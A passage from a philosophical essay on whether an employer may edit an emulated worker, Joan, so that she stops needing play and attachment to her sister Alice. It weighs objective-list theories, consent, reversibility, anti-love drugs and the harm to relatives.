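The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods, including play and sociability, whose fullest form is friendship. He thinks each is worth having for its own sake, and that there is no common scale on which more of one could make up for less of another. He accepts that some people have little or no taste for friendship, but thinks they would be wrong to conclude that it is not a good. On his view, the edit changes Joan's taste for friendship but not its value, so she is missing something good whether or not she notices.

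Martha Nussbaum reaches a similar verdict for different reasons. She lists ten central capabilities, things a decent society should enable people to do. They include being able to laugh and play, to love other people and grieve for them, and to live with and for others, which she calls affiliation. She thinks people should have these capabilities whether or not they use them. A Joan who chose to spend 16 hours a day on contracts because she loved them would keep her capability for play, but a Joan who could no longer play would not.

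Nussbaum's view is harder to apply when the editor removes only the need, since Joan could still pick up the fiddle. But she also warns that people who have long gone without something may stop wanting it, as women without schooling may come to think that education is not for them. An edit would produce the same contentment in an afternoon, and Nussbaum does not take such contentment as proof that nothing is missing.

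Lists like these face a serious objection. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that nothing can be good for a person if it could never appeal to her, even when she was fully informed and thinking clearly. If no amount of reflection would make the edited Joan care about Alice, it seems odd to say that Alice is good for her. Finnis and Nussbaum could reply that Joan did care about Alice until the edit removed her capacity to. That reply is convincing for a person who had the capacity and lost it, but less so for a mind that never had it.

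Some writers also think play would be the best part of a perfect life. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts the rules against it because she wants to play golf. Suits argued that in a world where machines did all the useful work, people would be left playing games. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, welcomes such a world. He thinks games let people develop skill for its own sake, and that the friendships, pains and satisfactions people find in them are real even though winning serves no larger purpose.

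Suits's argument looks like a strong case against pruning, because it treats play as something work should make room for. But Suits ended with a doubt. His main character, a talking grasshopper, fears that most people would find their lives worthless if they learned they were only playing games. This gives some support to an employer who thinks useful work matters more to people than play.

Danaher's defence of skill also suggests that a pruned Joan could still have some good in her life. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that people can develop virtues within almost any practice they pursue seriously. Checking contracts could be such a practice, and Joan might become very careful at it and proud of her work. But Danaher thinks that the need to earn money distorts skilled work. He also accepts that people are free only if their aims don't result from manipulation by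 others. Joan would not meet that condition, because her employer would have arranged for her to want nothing but contracts.

Attachment raises a further problem for the 24 units. Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021), in *The Technological Future of Love*, observe that people in love usually see each other as irreplaceable. Most people would doubt that someone loved a partner they would happily trade for a better one. The paper is about romance, but the same is true of sisters. Joan does not value Alice as a source of five units an hour, and would be insulted by an offer of the same enjoyment from somebody else. The philosopher Michael Stocker argued more generally in 1976 that someone who seeks only pleasure from friends does not care about the friends themselves.

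This shows why Joan would refuse the trade before the edit. It is weaker evidence that she is worse off afterwards, because by then she no longer sees Alice that way. Defenders of attachment have to say either that Joan's earlier view still counts or that the bond was good for her regardless of how she later felt about it.

### Blind chickens and contented workers

Bernard Rollin, a philosopher who wrote about farm animals, took the opposite side to Finnis and Nussbaum. He thought it acceptable to change an animal's nature, provided the changed animals fared no worse than their parent stock would have without the change. He considered a hen genetically engineered to be satisfied with laying her eggs in a bare cage. He would rather have improved the cage, but he did not think altering the hen was wrong in itself.

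The principle's effect depends on which life we compare with the changed animal's. Applied to Joan, it allows the edit if the alternative is a ban on calls that leaves her at −16 units, and forbids it if the alternative is her old life at 24. An employer who sets her hours also decides which alternative she faces. Rollin wrote about farms where bare cages seemed likely to stay. Joan's employer has no such excuse in jobs that short-lived copies can do, because sharing one evening among a thousand copies takes almost no time per copy.

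In 2008 Paul Thompson, who works on the ethics of farming, drew attention to a strain of chickens that are born blind and seem to suffer less from crowding than sighted birds. If welfare is all that matters, a farmer who must crowd his birds should apparently prefer blind ones, yet many people find the idea repellent. Thompson thought the usual theories of animal ethics had trouble explaining why.

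One explanation for the difficulty is that each blind chicken in the example was blind from the start, and if the farmer had chosen sighted stock, a different bird would have hatched. The edit, by contrast, takes something from Joan, a particular person with a sister. This makes the case against pruning her stronger than the case against breeding blind chickens.

Copies that start from an edited template are a less clear case. They resemble the blind chickens in that none has ever run without the edit, but each remembers growing up with Alice and loving her. If a copy carries on Joan's life, then every copy has lost Alice. If each copy is a new person, perhaps only the original lost her, but one might then object to the firm creating a thousand people with less to enjoy.

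In his reply to Alexander, Hanson also defends work-centred lives. He says most of the people we respect and celebrate are workaholics. He cites Alexander himself, a psychiatrist with a demanding job who also writes long essays, and finds it strange that Alexander would see value only in his few hours of leisure. Hanson claims less expertise about the value of an emulation economy than about what it would be like.

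He is right that a life devoted to work can be very good, and Alexander would find it hard to deny this about his own life. But the workaholics people admire usually still have friends and a sense of humour, and writing long essays that no employer requires is close to play. The example supports letting Joan work as much as she likes, but it does little to show that she would live well if she could do nothing else.

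Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but Bostrom points out that we can infer little from this about how an edited mind would feel. He notes in a footnote that the outcome might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds, even if every worker were always pleased with it. In his earlier essay, he says that a world of conscious workers who never did anything for its own sake would be "radically impoverished".

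### Agreeing to the edit and undoing it

Joan might consent to the edit, since an archive keeper facing ten solitary years could reasonably prefer not to miss anyone. If she understood the edit, chose it freely and had a decent alternative, stopping her would be hard to justify.

That last condition is difficult to meet when wages are near the cost of hardware. If Joan would lose her job by refusing the edit, and could not pay to run without the job, her signature is weak evidence of what she wants. A firm that owned her template would not even need the signature. Her one decision would also apply to every later copy. Each copy would remember agreeing, but Joan may have imagined only one tired evening of archive work when she agreed on behalf of ten thousand copies.

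Joan also cannot find out what the edit is like by asking somebody who has had it. The firm could edit one copy, let it work for a subjective year and bring it back to talk to her. The copy would probably say it was fine, whether the edit had done no harm or had taken something valuable and removed the means of missing it. Joan would learn more by asking the copy to describe its last conversation with Alice, or by watching it listen to a recording of the two of them laughing.

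If Joan never agreed to the edit but is content anyway, should somebody undo it? A similar question arises in dementia care. Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He held that wishes she had expressed while competent should govern her care, even against her current interests. The law professor Rebecca Dresser objected that carers should attend to the person in front of them. Dworkin's view would support restoring Joan because she would never have wanted the edit. On Dresser's view, a rescuer would need to show that restoring her would be good for Joan as she now is.

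It is easier to argue for restoring Joan than Margo. Doctors cannot give Margo her memory back, but an editor who had turned down a signal could turn it up again. Joan could then judge both lives from experience. The edited Joan might still refuse, since she has no wish to start missing Alice and could reasonably say that she is being asked to accept pain for a pleasure she does not want.

If the edit were reversed years later, Joan might want her sister Alice again, only to learn that Alice had long ago stopped expecting to hear from her, or had died. Joan could then feel all at once the distress that the edit had prevented. Restoring a copy saved before the edit would erase those years from Joan's memory without changing what had happened to Alice.

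Of the four changes, a ban is the easiest to reverse and removing an ability is probably the hardest, since an editor would have to rebuild skills as well as restore a signal. Bostrom thinks it would be very valuable to arrange an emulation economy so that somebody could step in if it went badly. The safety pact he suggested elsewhere would let an unedited copy of Joan step in and reverse her edit.

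### Drugs that end love

Ethicists have already debated whether people should be able to end an attachment with drugs. Nyholm and colleagues use the term "anti-love drugs" for drugs that might help somebody leave a bad relationship or recover from one. No drug exists for this purpose, and the nearest thing at present is the side effects of medicines prescribed for other conditions.

Brian Earp, Olga Wudarczyk, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for such drugs in 2013. One of their examples is a woman who stays with a violent partner because she still loves him. They argued that using a drug could be justified under four conditions:

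- The love is clearly harmful and needs to end one way or another.
- The person wants to use the drug, or at least would not be using it against her will.
- It helps her to follow her considered goals over her immediate feelings.
- She could not overcome those feelings without it.

Joan's love for Alice fails the first condition, since it harms only her employer's output. The edit may also fail the third, because when Joan thinks clearly about her life she wants to ring her sister, whereas the woman with the violent partner wants to be free of her love. Ending that one love would also leave the woman able to fall in love again with somebody kinder, but removing attachment altogether would prevent any future bond.

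The difference between these cases could be hard to maintain in practice. Nyholm has objected that love drugs might encourage people to see love as a means to something else, such as good health, when most people value it for itself. Earp disagrees with him about how serious this is, and they did not settle the question in *The Technological Future of Love*, which they co-wrote. Both think such risks call for better design and regulation, and that a ban should generally be a last resort. Nyholm's worry applies more strongly to an employer than to a patient, because the employer has a financial reason to describe ordinary affection as a problem.

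One version of Joan might satisfy all four conditions. Suppose a copy will spend twenty years in the archive and will never speak to her sister Alice again, because Alice cannot keep up with a thousand Joans. The copy grieves for Alice, who is alive and talking to other Joans. She has tried to get over it and cannot, and she asks for help. Refusing her would be cruel, but she needs only relief from that longing, and she could keep the ability to love whoever comes to work in the archive next. The firm could also have avoided the problem by asking Alice whether she wanted to be copied too.

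### The people left behind

Suppose the editor removes Joan's ability to feel attached, and Alice has not agreed to the edit. When Alice rings, Joan answers politely and asks after her health, but Alice can tell that something is wrong. Nyholm and colleagues mention the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a woman has her memories of a former boyfriend erased. He is badly hurt, although she feels nothing. The edit might hurt Alice more than the erasure hurts him, since Joan remembers everything and still does not care.

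The closest real comparison is probably a form of frontotemporal dementia that changes behaviour before it damages memory. People who have it often lose warmth and sympathy for their families, and many do not notice that they have changed. Their partners tend to report a heavier burden than the partners of people with Alzheimer's disease. The loss of affection is only part of that burden, because the illness also causes reckless and tactless behaviour. It is hard to mourn somebody who is still present but has changed beyond recognition, a situation the family therapist Pauline Boss calls "ambiguous loss".

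Joan's colleagues would lose something smaller. Held and Špinka review evidence that play is contagious. Rats play more when they live with a more playful partner, and seeing others play can prompt an animal to play. They suggest that raising play in a few members of a group could lift the rest. If that also works in reverse, editing Joan would mean less fun for her unedited colleagues. Not everyone would mind. Adult squirrel monkeys in captivity can find the persistent play of the young very stressful, and some of Joan's colleagues may dislike her jokes.

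A firm that wanted to spare Alice could keep one unedited Joan running, with free evenings, to phone her as before. The cost would be small next to the wages of a thousand edited copies. This would protect Alice's relationship with her sister as long as Alice did not think of the other thousand as her sister too. If she did, she would know that nearly all the Joans had stopped caring about her, and that the one who still phoned was running because the firm had decided to pay for it.
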